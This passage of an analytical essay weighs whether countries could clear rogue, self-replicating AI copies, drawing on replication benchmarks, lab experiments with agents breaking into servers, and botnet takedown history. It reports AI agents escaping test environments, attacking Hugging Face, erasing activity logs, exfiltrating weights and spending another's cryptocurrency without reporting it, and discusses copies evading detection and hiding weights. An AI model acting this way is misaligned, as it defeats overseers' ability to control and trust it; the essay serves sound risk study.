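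Measles survives only by spreading from person to person, but an AI copy could run on one server for years without spreading. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance each month of finding each copy, and nothing replaces the ones they find. A single copy has a 28% chance of lasting a year. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one lasts a year is 99.9%, provided that finding one does not help investigators find the others. Real copies would probably leave similar traces, so the true figure would be lower.

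For AI copies, the effective reproduction number (R) is the number of attempts each copy makes to replicate before someone shuts it down, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, so R would exceed 1 if more than one in 240 succeeded. If companies found intruders within a day, more than one in 24 would have to succeed.

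This calculation assumes that suitable machines are plentiful, which is doubtful. Few servers on the internet have the right chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that an agent could reach and break into.

A government that does not cooperate would not look for rogue copies, but the owners of the machines still might. A university would want to know why its chips were busy all night, and a cloud company would cut off a customer who stopped paying. Copies on hijacked machines would meet some resistance in any country. A copy on a rented server would meet much less if its bills were paid, and less still if people were helping it. Air and colleagues believe that criminals and government-aligned groups both have reasons to release self-replicating agents. Both could supply the agents with hardware and money,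 at least until they lost control of them.

### Tests of the separate skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills that replication requires. Its tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model on new computers and keeping access to them. In the 2025 results that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts would score 50%. An agent on the internet could also try ten times, but each failure might alert somebody.

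By the third quarter of 2025, the best models were strong at obtaining computing power and money but weak at installing themselves and keeping their access, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute tested them in simplified, controlled environments. It cautions that a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

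RepliBench scores each skill separately, but a real copy would need all of them in sequence. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 41% of the time. Still, Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### From copying to breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves from start to finish. Qwen2.5-32B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. The main objection is that the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine. The experiment showed that a model could install a copy of itself, but it didn't test whether the model could gain access to a machine without the owner's permission.

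Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, added that step in 2026. They placed an agent on one computer and told it to break into a second, which had a single planted weakness and no further defences. The agent then had to transfer a model to the second computer and start it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Attempts | Working copies |
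|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but a model that usually refuses is less dangerous than a reader would conclude from the table.

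Breaking in was often easier than copying. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. This matches the weakness the AI Security Institute found in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had largely overcome it nine months later.

The 81% is Claude's success rate at copying a Qwen model, not itself. To copy itself, Claude would first have had to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the test did not involve. The new copy would also have been a Qwen model, with Qwen's lower success rate at making further copies.

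The researchers also tested longer chains with Qwen3.5-122B, starting each new round from a copy that an earlier agent had set up. Success fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third, though the targets differed. With one attempt per round, an agent would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, while a generation of measles takes roughly two weeks. National borders made no difference. But the researchers had rented the servers, planted weaknesses in them and arranged for each copy to reach the next target, so the agent never had to search the internet for a suitable machine.

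Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considered the speed of improvement the new part of the study. That seems fair because, although the individual success rates depend on targets that the researchers made easy, the targets stayed the same while the models changed.

### Worms that carry a model

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one around a downloadable model that runs on a single chip. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network.

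Ordinary worms rely on a fixed set of software flaws, so people can stop them by patching those flaws. This worm worked out a different approach for each machine, and it exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. A country could not protect itself against such a worm by patching a fixed list of flaws once.

However, most of the infected machines lacked a suitable chip for running the model, so they depended on infected machines that had one to answer their queries. Defenders could therefore have cut them off from the model by finding every machine that ran it. There might have been several such machines at once, but finding them would have taken a much smaller search than one of the whole network.

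Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a worm could do without powerful chips. The two Anthropic researchers split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold the model alone. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total.

The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so the boxes produced roughly 1,000 words an hour. An attack that required 50,000 words of reasoning would take about two days. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a worm to double in days rather than minutes. If it doubled every three days, it would still grow from one group of devices to a million in two months, as long as it kept finding new ones.

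According to the article, the researchers also calculated that two million hijacked devices, the size of one real network of infected devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined output of 40 H100 chips. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour. Hijacked devices would be a poor source of computing power, but they would have the advantage that nobody could switch them all off from one place.

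In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on a simulated network of eight devices. Using GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was installing a different model, with 8 billion weights, so this experiment also didn't show a model copying itself.

Smaller models completed many of the steps but could not combine them. When they left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Extrapolating from past progress, Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. But matching it on this simplified test would not mean that small models could spread on real devices.

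Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the study's conclusions. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had orders to spread, and the target machines required no password. Because of these conditions, the experiment doesn't show that agents can break into computers. His criticism applies less to the research as a whole, because the agents in the Palisade and Toronto tests did have to break in, though the researchers had made it easy.

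### Surviving people who fight back

These tests all measured whether a copy could start. Rogue copies abroad would matter to a cleared country only if they kept running, possibly while people tried to remove them.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no systems to detect or block intruders, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. Defenders would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the copies in either study. A copy moves a very large file, starts a new AI service and uses its chips heavily. These signs would attract more attention at a dentist's office than in a data centre, where legitimate AI companies do the same things every day.

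One experiment comes a little closer to testing survival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down services that an AI agent has deployed, so the agent is under continual threat of termination. But unlike human defenders, this process does not investigate, share what it learns or ask a bank to freeze an account.

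The tests therefore leave R outside the laboratory almost entirely unknown. They give reasonable estimates of the chance of success against an easy target, but R depends just as much on how many easy targets exist and how long a copy would last on one, which the tests do not measure.

### Whether a model would try

Air and colleagues cite several experiments on whether models that can copy themselves will do so without being told to. In a 2025 experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when they were under pressure and had access to a suitable computer cluster. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of trials without that training.

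These results show that the behaviour can occur in particular circumstances, which the researchers had designed. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests.

A model could also acquire computing power without any wish to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train models to pursue a task by almost any means, which gives the models a reason to take more computing power if it helps. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Pursuit of a task seems a more likely origin for a rogue copy than a desire for self-preservation, because companies already reward persistence. Such a copy might stop when it finished its task, or keep running because nobody had told it to stop.

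### Incidents outside the laboratory

The most serious known incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026. Several models that the company was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Investigators at first seemed to be dealing with one or two agents, but METR later found that about 700 had taken part over six days (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability.

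Whether these agents were rogue AI copies depends on what counts as control. OpenAI had not authorised the attack and had lost control of what the agents were doing. But the agents were part of its testing, and the company could presumably switch off the machines that ran them. A country clearing its territory of rogue AI would care most about the ability to switch the agents off.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, makes a similar distinction and uses the Hugging Face attack as his main example. He writes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but in October 2026 he still described full escape as hypothetical.

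OpenAI's agents also caused trouble on websites around the world. Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates computer intrusions, found that the agents had accessed data from 55 sites, including those of the CDC and the Mayo Clinic. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation covered March to 20 September and that most of the data was public. The agents had also tried to create accounts, and the investigators found signs that the agents had erased some records of their activity. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September, weeks after OpenAI published its findings on the July attack.

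These cases give some indication of how long a copy might run before anyone finds it. OpenAI is a large company with security staff, full access to its own machines and a strong interest in avoiding scandal, yet its agents engaged in unauthorised activity that outsiders were piecing together months later. A copy on a neglected server in a country that was not looking for rogue AI might well go unnoticed for longer.

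There is also some evidence on whether a rogue AI could pay for servers. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model with no funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not mention it in its report. Test cryptocurrency normally has no cash value, so it would not have paid for a server. A December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba offers a more direct example. According to Live Science, their experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency, which turns computing power into money. Neither agent is known to have used the cryptocurrency to keep itself running.

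### Weights that anyone can download

A company that keeps its model's weights private can guard them. For a rogue copy to reach another country, somebody or something would have to get the weights out. The file, at 5 terabytes, would take about 11 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy would then need a data centre to run in. Cooperating countries could greatly reduce the risk of a copy getting out by protecting a small number of companies.

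Downloadable models remove the first of these obstacles. Every model that copied itself in the Palisade tests was already available to the public, so people in many countries can lawfully hold the same file, and no one needs to move it secretly across a border. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights again from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine to the second, although nobody had suggested this.

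A cleared country could therefore acquire a new rogue copy without receiving one from abroad. An agent running elsewhere would need to send only a short set of instructions to a machine inside the country, which could then fetch the weights from a local source. The new copy might also originate inside the country, for example if a careless user set up an agent and lost track of it. Inspecting large files at the border would not detect either kind of copy.

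Removing a model from Hugging Face would stop new downloads from there, but it would not delete the copies people already had. The developer also cannot correct those copies. Anyone holding the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful tasks, as Air and colleagues note.

Downloadable models used to be much less capable than private ones, which limited the danger, but that protection does not last long. In about a year, a downloadable model that fits on one chip overtook a leading private model at replicating itself. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts in 2026, while Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest private models of May 2025, had managed 6% on the same task. The comparison is not exact, because the Qwen model had a second agent to handle the copying.

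Companies also run downloadable models lawfully, and a government clearing rogue copies would have no reason to remove those. Inspectors would therefore have to tell rogue copies from lawful ones on the same kinds of machine, and they couldn't do it by comparing the weights, which would be identical.

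## What clean-ups of worms and botnets show

No country is known to have tried to clear rogue AI copies from its territory, but police, governments and companies have been removing other self-copying software from computers for decades. These clean-ups are in some ways a closer comparison than measles, because malicious software spreads over the same internet as an AI copy would, can cross a border in seconds, and can reinfect a cleaned machine unless somebody also fixes the weakness that let it in.

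Many worms turn the computers they infect into a botnet, a network of machines (bots) that carry out an operator's orders. The bots usually get those orders from a command server, but in a peer-to-peer botnet they pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize.

In a takedown, police or security companies cut the operator off from the infected machines, typically by seizing the command servers or the domain names that lead to them. They can then redirect the machines to a sinkhole, a server they control that logs every machine that connects. The malicious software usually stays on the machines until someone removes it.

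### Conficker's slow decline

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. Two months later, a third of machines still lacked the fix. Each infected machine checked 250 new domain names a day for instructions. An industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, worked out the names in advance, then registered or blocked them. Many of the names led to sinkholes, servers that logged most of the infected machines in the world.

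*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compares 62 countries using the logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The operators lost control of the botnet early on, so the figures mostly reflect how well people cleaned up. Some internet providers give customers a new address every day, which can make one infected machine look like several, so the researchers counted addresses per hour. They then divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers.

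Infections rose until the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, which happened around the end of 2010 in most countries. They then fell by a fairly constant percentage each year. The median decline was 37%, ranging from about 23% in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, infections halve every 18 months, and a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

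### National clean-up programmes

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes against botnets. These typically collected data on infected machines and passed it to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers and help them remove the software. Asghari and colleagues expected Conficker to decline faster in these countries, but found no sign that it did. The test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

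With only six such countries, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers ran their own programmes, home internet providers' share of infected machines fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so their customers' machines got clean faster than others in the country. Finland has had a system for warning and helping customers since 2005, and its infection rates have been low for years. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of the later Dutch programme, also found the Netherlands among the least infected of the countries it compared. But similar rich countries without programmes had low rates too, so this evidence doesn't establish that the programmes worked.

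Unlicensed software was a much better predictor. Other things being equal, infections per user of a vulnerable version of Windows peaked 5.5 times as high in countries where unlicensed software was common as in countries where it was rare. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates, which would have fixed the flaw. Unlicensed software and a measure of digital development together explained 78% of the variation in these peaks. The worst-affected countries had many machines that nobody maintained, and may never have refused to cooperate.

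Providers may also have seen little reason to act against a botnet that no longer received commands. Two North American companies told the researchers that they had warned customers, but some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Leaving these machines infected was risky because the weaknesses that let in one worm can let in another. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. A stricter, day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6%.

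Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker at the end of the study. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports more than 700,000 infected addresses almost seven years after the worm appeared. According to CircleID's *What Are the Internet Domains Connected to the Conficker Botnet?* (2021), the worm was no longer among the world's top threats by 2021 but could still infect older versions of Windows. If a million infections had kept falling at the median rate since 2014, about 3,000 would remain in late 2026. At the slowest countries' rate, about 40,000 would remain.

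### Mozi, a botnet without an operator

The Mozi botnet infected routers, video recorders and other household devices. In August 2023 someone sent the infected devices a kill switch, an update that replaced the original Mozi software and closed some of the ports other machines could use to reach them. The security company ESET reported that activity collapsed in India on 8 August and in China on 16 August. The sender had the private keys needed to sign the update, so ESET suspected either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to help.

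The kill switch did not eliminate the botnet. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022. Either the botnet had partly grown back since its collapse or the studies measured different parts of it.

Nobody seems to be running Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or new commands, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. The average infection lasted only 49 hours, yet the number of infections stayed roughly stable for months, so R must be about 1. At 49 hours per infection, the infected population would turn over about 180 times a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers could miss the beginning and end of an infection.

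Mozi would count as endemic by the standard used for measles. Two years after the kill switch, India and China were still among the ten countries with the most infected devices. The software may have survived there on devices that the kill switch missed, or it may have come back from abroad. Comparing samples would hardly show which happened, with only five versions in circulation.

The number of infected addresses on one network in Pakistan rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices. If so, these devices were new hosts open to infection, like unvaccinated children born after a measles campaign.

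### Takedowns followed by a return

Police took down Emotet, then one of the largest botnets, in January 2021. It returned that November, when machines in another botnet, Trickbot, began installing a new version.

The Qakbot takedown of August 2023 went further by removing the software from victims' machines. The FBI routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers and directed infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Authorities in seven countries took part and seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) reports that the operator's database listed more than 700,000 infections in 230 countries.

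But the people behind Qakbot remained free. The FBI says the alleged leader, Gallyamov, kept supplying malware to ransomware gangs by other methods (U.S. Department of Justice). Police had to act against Qakbot again in May 2025, 21 months after the first takedown (Riehle, 2025, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*).

That second action was part of Operation Endgame, a series of international takedowns that began in May 2024. The first round led to four arrests and the seizure of more than 2,000 domain names, according to Fortune (2024). The main rounds since then have often hit the same targets:

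| Round | Main targets | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Trickbot, Bumblebee, Smokeloader and others | Over 100 |
| May 2025 | Trickbot, Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot and others | About 300 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 |

Police targeted Trickbot and Bumblebee again after a year, and StealC again after less than five months. A second action doesn't prove that the malware had fully recovered, since police may have gone after parts they missed the first time. But Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* confirms that the May 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first takedowns. Four of the six botnets that Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish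 Malware Infrastructure* lists for May 2024 are not among the later targets, though they may have survived in some form.

The five rounds took roughly 2,000 servers offline. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025* counted 21,425 command servers in the second half of 2025 alone, 24% more than in the previous six months. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but new servers are clearly easy to obtain.

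Clean-ups can also leave most vulnerable machines unsecured. In June 2026, police removed SocGholish from 14,971 websites, but they found stolen login details for about 1.4 million sites. Unless the owners changed their passwords, criminals could infect any of them.

The worm Retadup, which spreads on USB drives, disappeared for much longer. Police seized its infrastructure in 2019, and the clean-up covered 850,000 computers, according to Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026). In November 2026, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reported that the worm was spreading new malware. Someone had revived its servers, according to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026). Reviving them would make most sense if infected machines were still trying to reach them, so some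 copies may well have survived for seven years.

### Operators and servers in uncooperative countries

Operators who live in a country that will not arrest them can start again after each takedown. The arrests in Operation Endgame took place in countries such as Ukraine, Armenia and Greece. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) lists eight participating countries for June 2026, all in western Europe or North America. Russia is not among them, although police link the SocGholish malware to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp.

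There is less evidence that botnets need servers in uncooperative countries to return. Some hosting companies ignore complaints about criminal customers, and Mohammed and colleagues mention this "bullet-proof" hosting as one way botnets resist takedowns. But criminals also use ordinary hosting in countries that cooperate. The botnet Sality, whose operator is probably in the Russian region of Bashkortostan, distributed software through domains that authorities seized in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. For botnets, uncooperative countries seem to matter mostly because criminals and their files are safe there.

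### Takedowns that held

Conficker's operators regained part of their botnet in March 2009 after the Working Group made two small mistakes. They used this access to install a version that generated 50,000 possible domain names a day, with about 100 endings such as .com. They also added a way for infected machines to update one another, and in April they began using some of these machines to sell fake antivirus software. The Working Group still kept the operators from controlling most of the botnet, and the operators eventually abandoned it.

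The takedown held because the domain names were predictable and the registries that control them kept cooperating. A single unblocked name could have let the operators back in, so this was a weakest-link problem, like eradicating measles. But blocking names is probably much cheaper for a registry than vaccinating children is for a government. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people who had used the botnet to sell the fake software.

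It is too early to say whether the Sality takedown of 31 August 2026 will hold. Sality had spread by itself since 2003 and had no central server. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online, but never verified their identity. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company joined the network and replaced the genuine entries in these lists with its own sinkholes. This cut more than 15,000 machines off from the operator.

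The operator could not easily repair the weakness, because an updated version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. But the malware is still on the machines. Police have announced no arrests, and the operator may try to build a new botnet (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

### What would carry over to AI copies

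The quick returns are weak evidence that copies surviving in one country will reinfect another, because Emotet, Qakbot and StealC had human operators who could rebuild even if police cleaned every machine. Someone with a file of AI weights could do the same. An AI copy might also do the operator's work itself, renting new servers and choosing new targets. A single surviving copy would then be as dangerous as an operator who had escaped arrest.

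Mozi and Conficker are better tests of what happens when nobody is in charge. Conficker infections declined steadily, while the number of Mozi infections stayed about the same. The most likely reason is that Conficker infected computers, which people eventually replace, whereas Mozi infected household devices, which often go without updates for years, and people keep connecting vulnerable ones.

Every botnet described here benefited from cheap, plentiful machines. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A router infected with Mozi still works, so its owner has little reason to check it. Large AI models would not have these advantages, because they need expensive chips that somebody pays for by the hour, but small models might if they become able to run on ordinary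 devices.

The successful takedowns relied on software that could not change how it operated. Defenders could predict Conficker's domain names, and Sality had the same weakness for 20 years. A capable AI copy might notice that something was wrong and change its methods. It would also not need a command server, so defenders would have to clear it machine by machine, which is the part of past clean-ups that has gone worst. If they removed AI copies only as fast as Conficker declined, each copy would last about two years on average, and the total would not fall if each successfully replicated at least once in that time.

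Governments would probably try harder to clear a rogue AI than they did to clear Conficker. Conficker was nearly harmless once its operators had lost control of it, and few people would expect that of a rogue AI. Large models also run in far fewer places than Windows does, so inspectors could concentrate on data centres instead of writing to millions of households.

In a clean-up of rogue AI, cooperating countries might find the uninstaller the hardest tool to replace. The FBI could use one to clean machines far beyond the seven countries that took part in the Qakbot takedown, because the bots ran commands from whoever controlled the servers. An AI copy abroad might not follow such commands, and the cooperating countries would then need help from the government or company that controlled the hardware.

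## The argument from measles to rogue AI, premise by premise

The histories of measles and botnets both suggest that cooperating countries could clear rogue AI copies from their territory but would have to keep doing it. The argument has four premises:

1. Copies survive in at least one country.
2. They keep reaching the cleared countries.
3. The cleared countries still have machines where a copy can run and spread.
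4. Officials do not find every arrival in time.

If all four are true, keeping a territory clear takes permanent effort and will sometimes fail.

"Fail" can mean two things. In the milder failure, rogue copies appear in cleared countries from time to time, but every chain of copies ends because each copy leads to less than one further copy on average. For measles, that would count as success. In the worse failure, a chain persists, which happens only if copies replace themselves faster than officials shut them down, at least in some places. The premises make the milder failure almost certain, but whether the worse one happens depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

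### Copies survive somewhere

Measles easily meets this condition, since about 100 countries have not been verified as free of endemic measles. The obvious objection for AI is that no system has fully escaped yet, and Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that month that a rogue AI spread across hijacked devices would have no central point to shut off, and that one expert saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems.

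These are fair reasons to doubt that the problem is imminent, but they hardly affect the argument, which already assumes that rogue copies exist and that governments are clearing them. The argument depends on whether some copies would remain abroad afterwards. The lack of novelty is not reassuring either, because Conficker was still infecting computers years after its operators abandoned it.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason to expect some copies of a rogue AI to survive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because developers save many versions of a model during training and spread them over many chips. Even a government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to other governments.

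Weights therefore seem nearly certain to survive a partial clearance. Running copies probably would too, but this is less certain because they also need hardware and power.

### They keep arriving

Measles kept reaching the United States for as long as the country had elimination status. Infected travellers do not choose a destination for its low immunity, but a capable AI copy might avoid countries where inspectors were looking for it. If all copies did this, few would reach the cleared countries.

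Some copies might well avoid the cooperating countries, but probably not all would. According to Barnett, most AI chips are in US data centres, so if the United States cooperated, a copy that avoided those countries would give up most of the world's suitable hardware. A worm that tries machines at random does so regardless of borders. People could also use weights already inside a cleared country to start new copies there.

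Blocking most arrivals would help, but in a country where R is above 1 it would only delay the first lasting chain of transmission, as with measles.

### Cleared countries can still host them

Measles finds new hosts because children are born susceptible. AI chips have to be acquired, and a government could in principle decide who gets them. If it supervised every machine capable of running a copy, copies arriving from abroad would have no unsupervised machine to run on, and their number would hardly matter. This objection would damage the argument more than any other if it were right.

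Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could find the big training centres fairly easily, but to deny copies a place to run, they would also have to supervise small clusters in universities, hospitals and offices, many of which run lawful models all day. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. A government could greatly cut the number of possible hosts, but it could hardly eliminate them all without giving up AI.

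### A reproduction number for AI copies

Whether an arrival dies out or takes hold depends on R. Researchers have long modelled malware as an epidemic with a reproduction number, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes. For AI copies, combining the number of attempts at replication and their chance of success into one daily rate gives

R = h × d

where h is the number of new hosts one copy gains per day and d is the average number of days before somebody shuts it down. A host is a machine, or a group of machines, that runs one copy.

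If a copy gains one new host every ten days and officials find it and shut it down after seven, R is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Each arrival then starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 copies, including itself. With 100 arrivals a year, the country would have about 330 copies a year, each running for seven days, so about six would be running at any moment. The country would rarely be free of rogue copies, even though each chain would die out.

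This leaves a small margin. R reaches 1 if officials take ten days instead of seven, or if a copy gains a host every seven days instead of every ten. If officials take 14 days, R is 1.4 and, assuming each copy has the same chance of being discovered every day, the number of copies doubles about every 24 days.

Faster replication proportionally shortens the time officials have to shut down a copy. If a copy gains one host a day, they would have a day on average, and if it gains one an hour, they would have an hour. Replication took roughly an hour in tests by Air and colleagues, though only on machines with planted weaknesses.

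R could rise above 1 without anyone noticing at first. Cheaper hardware would create more possible hosts, and a newly discovered software flaw could expose thousands of machines overnight. Copies would take longer to discover if the responsible agency's budget were cut, or if they learned to look like ordinary customers of a cloud company.

The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has measured h or d for a rogue AI copy outside a laboratory. The formula also assumes that copies never run out of hosts and that officials find them one at a time. In practice, one discovery might expose fifty other copies, which would greatly lower R. But the formula also leaves out human operators, who could start new copies whenever they liked.

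### Some arrivals go unnoticed

Only three of the 26 measles outbreaks that PAHO reviewed met all its indicators for an early response. Defenders ought to do better against rogue AI, because computers keep logs and defenders could use their own AI to read them around the clock.

Even so, some copies will get through if enough arrive. If officials have a 99% chance of catching each copy before it replicates, and 100 arrive in a year, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

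Officials can miss a copy without disaster when R is below 1, but a few long-lived copies can push R above 1. Suppose officials find 90% of copies after two days and the other 10% after 100 days. The average is 11.8 days, so if each copy gains a host every ten days, R is 1.18. An agency that looked only at typical cases would report a response time of two days and believe it had a wide margin of safety. A health ministry that relies on national vaccination averages can make a similar mistake.

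### Where AI is harder than measles

Clearing a machine gives it no lasting immunity, so the number of copies would level off instead of collapsing as a measles epidemic does. If R is 1.4 when nearly all suitable machines are unoccupied, copies would eventually occupy 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%, of those machines and stay at about that level. Owners can fix the weakness that let a copy in, but a capable copy may find another. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) offers a better comparison than measles here, because an island cleared of rats can get them again.

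Copies could also spread much faster than measles. In the 72 hours that PAHO allows for starting vaccination around a suspected measles case, a copy that gained a host every hour could go through 72 rounds of replication. Officials could not wait for a meeting, so much of the defence would have to be automatic.

Unlike measles, an AI's weights can sit dormant on a disk for years. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore distinguishes between containing a rogue AI, which stops it from operating freely, and neutralizing it, which removes the threat. If officials lift restrictions before neutralizing the AI, it could operate freely again. In one scenario, a rogue AI hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the model when restrictions ease. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model distributed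 this way might run extremely slowly. The scenario is speculative, but a person with a backup could restart the model much more easily. Even after 12 months without a running copy, a country could not be sure that none would start.

AI copies might also adapt much more readily than the measles virus. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection would outcompete the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, of which 9,900 have an R of 0.7 and 100 hide well enough to have an R of 1.2. After ten generations, about 900 copies remain, and officials could truthfully report a 91% reduction. But about 620 of those copies hide well, so the total is about to rise again. Differences in how well copies hide would have to come from their instructions, tools and notes, or from retraining. A capable copy might also adapt without selection, by planning ahead and renting servers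 in several countries before anyone started looking.

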